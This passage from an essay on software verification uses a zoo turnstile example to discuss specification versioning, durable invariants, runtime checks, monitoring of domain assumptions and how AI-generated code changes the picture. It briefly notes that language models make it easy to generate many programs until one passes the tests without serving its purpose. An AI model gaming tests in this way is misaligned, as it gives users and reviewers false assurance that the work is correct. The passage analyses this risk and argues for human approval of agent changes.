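The simplest remedy for an outdated specification is to number its versions and record which program, tests and assumptions belong to each. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on AI and software engineering, recommends also recording how the user's original intent became a specification, and how and why that specification changed. If a test fails after the zoo introduces season tickets, the record shows whether the test checks a rule that the zoo has withdrawn. If it does, the team can delete the test. Otherwise the failure is probably a regression. This works only if people keep the record up to date, since numbering versions does not reveal when the zoo's rules have changed.

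A team can also choose invariants that are likely to still hold after the requirements change. The zoo's rule that entries never exceed coins fails when somebody enters with a season ticket. "Entries never exceed admissions granted" would still hold, because a coin and a ticket can each grant an admission. The proof about the barrier could then stay as it was, and the developer would only have to verify the new code that grants admissions. However, the more durable rule is weaker, because a program that grants an admission to everyone who walks up satisfies it. The zoo still needs a rule about who should be granted admission, and that rule will keep changing.

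Runtime checks test a condition while the program is running. The 1979 correspondent pointed out that a program can always check whether an input is within its limits before proceeding. The square-root program, for instance, could refuse numbers too large for 32-bit arithmetic. De Millo and colleagues worried that people who trusted a proof would leave out such checks. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, who had made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs should not have any. The criticism was fair because a proof relies on assumptions, and a check can still help when one of them fails. Somebody must also decide what the program does when a check fails, and that decision is a new requirement. For example, if the turnstile software counts more pushes than admissions, it could lock the barrier or call a member of staff.

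Monitoring domain assumptions means checking whether the world still behaves as W describes. The turnstile software can detect each push, so it can warn the zoo if two pushes come less than 760 milliseconds apart. It cannot measure the time between a push and the entry that follows, because it has no sensor for entries. It also cannot detect people climbing the fence. A monitor can check an assumption only if somebody has listed it and the machine can sense the events involved.

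It is also better to monitor a condition that changes before the harm occurs. By the time the software detects a push that came too soon, a visitor may already be inside without paying. At Warsaw, a warning that too little weight was on the wheels would have come when the aircraft was already on the runway, but its approach speed could be measured before it landed.

Burns and colleagues want AI systems to monitor running software continuously and repair it, but note that organisations do not yet trust agents to rewrite and redeploy code without human approval. That caution is sensible when an assumption breaks, even if the agent programs very well. If visitors start moving through the turnstile faster, the zoo can change the software, adjust the turnstile or accept a few free entries, but an agent has no authority to choose among these options.

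### What is new about generated software?

Changing requirements are not new. One of the 1979 letters, from Richard Hill of the research company A.C. Nielsen, cites a survey of 69 computing departments, which spent 48% of their staff time on maintaining and enhancing existing software. Enhancements for users took 40% of that time, or about 19% of all staff time. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% of it, or about 8% of all staff time.

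The amount of code is new. Burns and colleagues warn that agents produce it faster than people can review it, and that generated tests may cover much of the code while confirming the wrong behaviour. Writing code by hand was slow, but it forced programmers to notice questions the request had left open, which they could then ask about. A team that only runs the finished program may never learn about those questions. Burns and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that the reasons behind design choices are "entirely lost" when a model generates the code. An agent can write down its reasons if asked, though a reviewer still has to read them.

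Language models also make it much easier to search for a program that passes the tests. Programmers could always write code that passed a test without serving its purpose, but few would write 100 versions and submit whichever one passed.

Proofs are getting cheaper, however, which makes verification more practical. Kleppmann argues that verification stayed rare because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expects AI to make verification mainstream. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, also wants developers to combine AI with formal specifications and proof tools.

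Faster proofs weaken the 1979 argument from change in particular. De Millo and colleagues thought that a "sufficiently fanatical researcher" might spend two or three years verifying a program, but only if the program was sure to stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all the VeriContest theorems in under two days, though a system the size of seL4 would be a much harder test. If proofs of larger systems become nearly as quick, a team could verify each version before the next request arrives, and software would no longer have to stay unchanged for years to be worth verifying.
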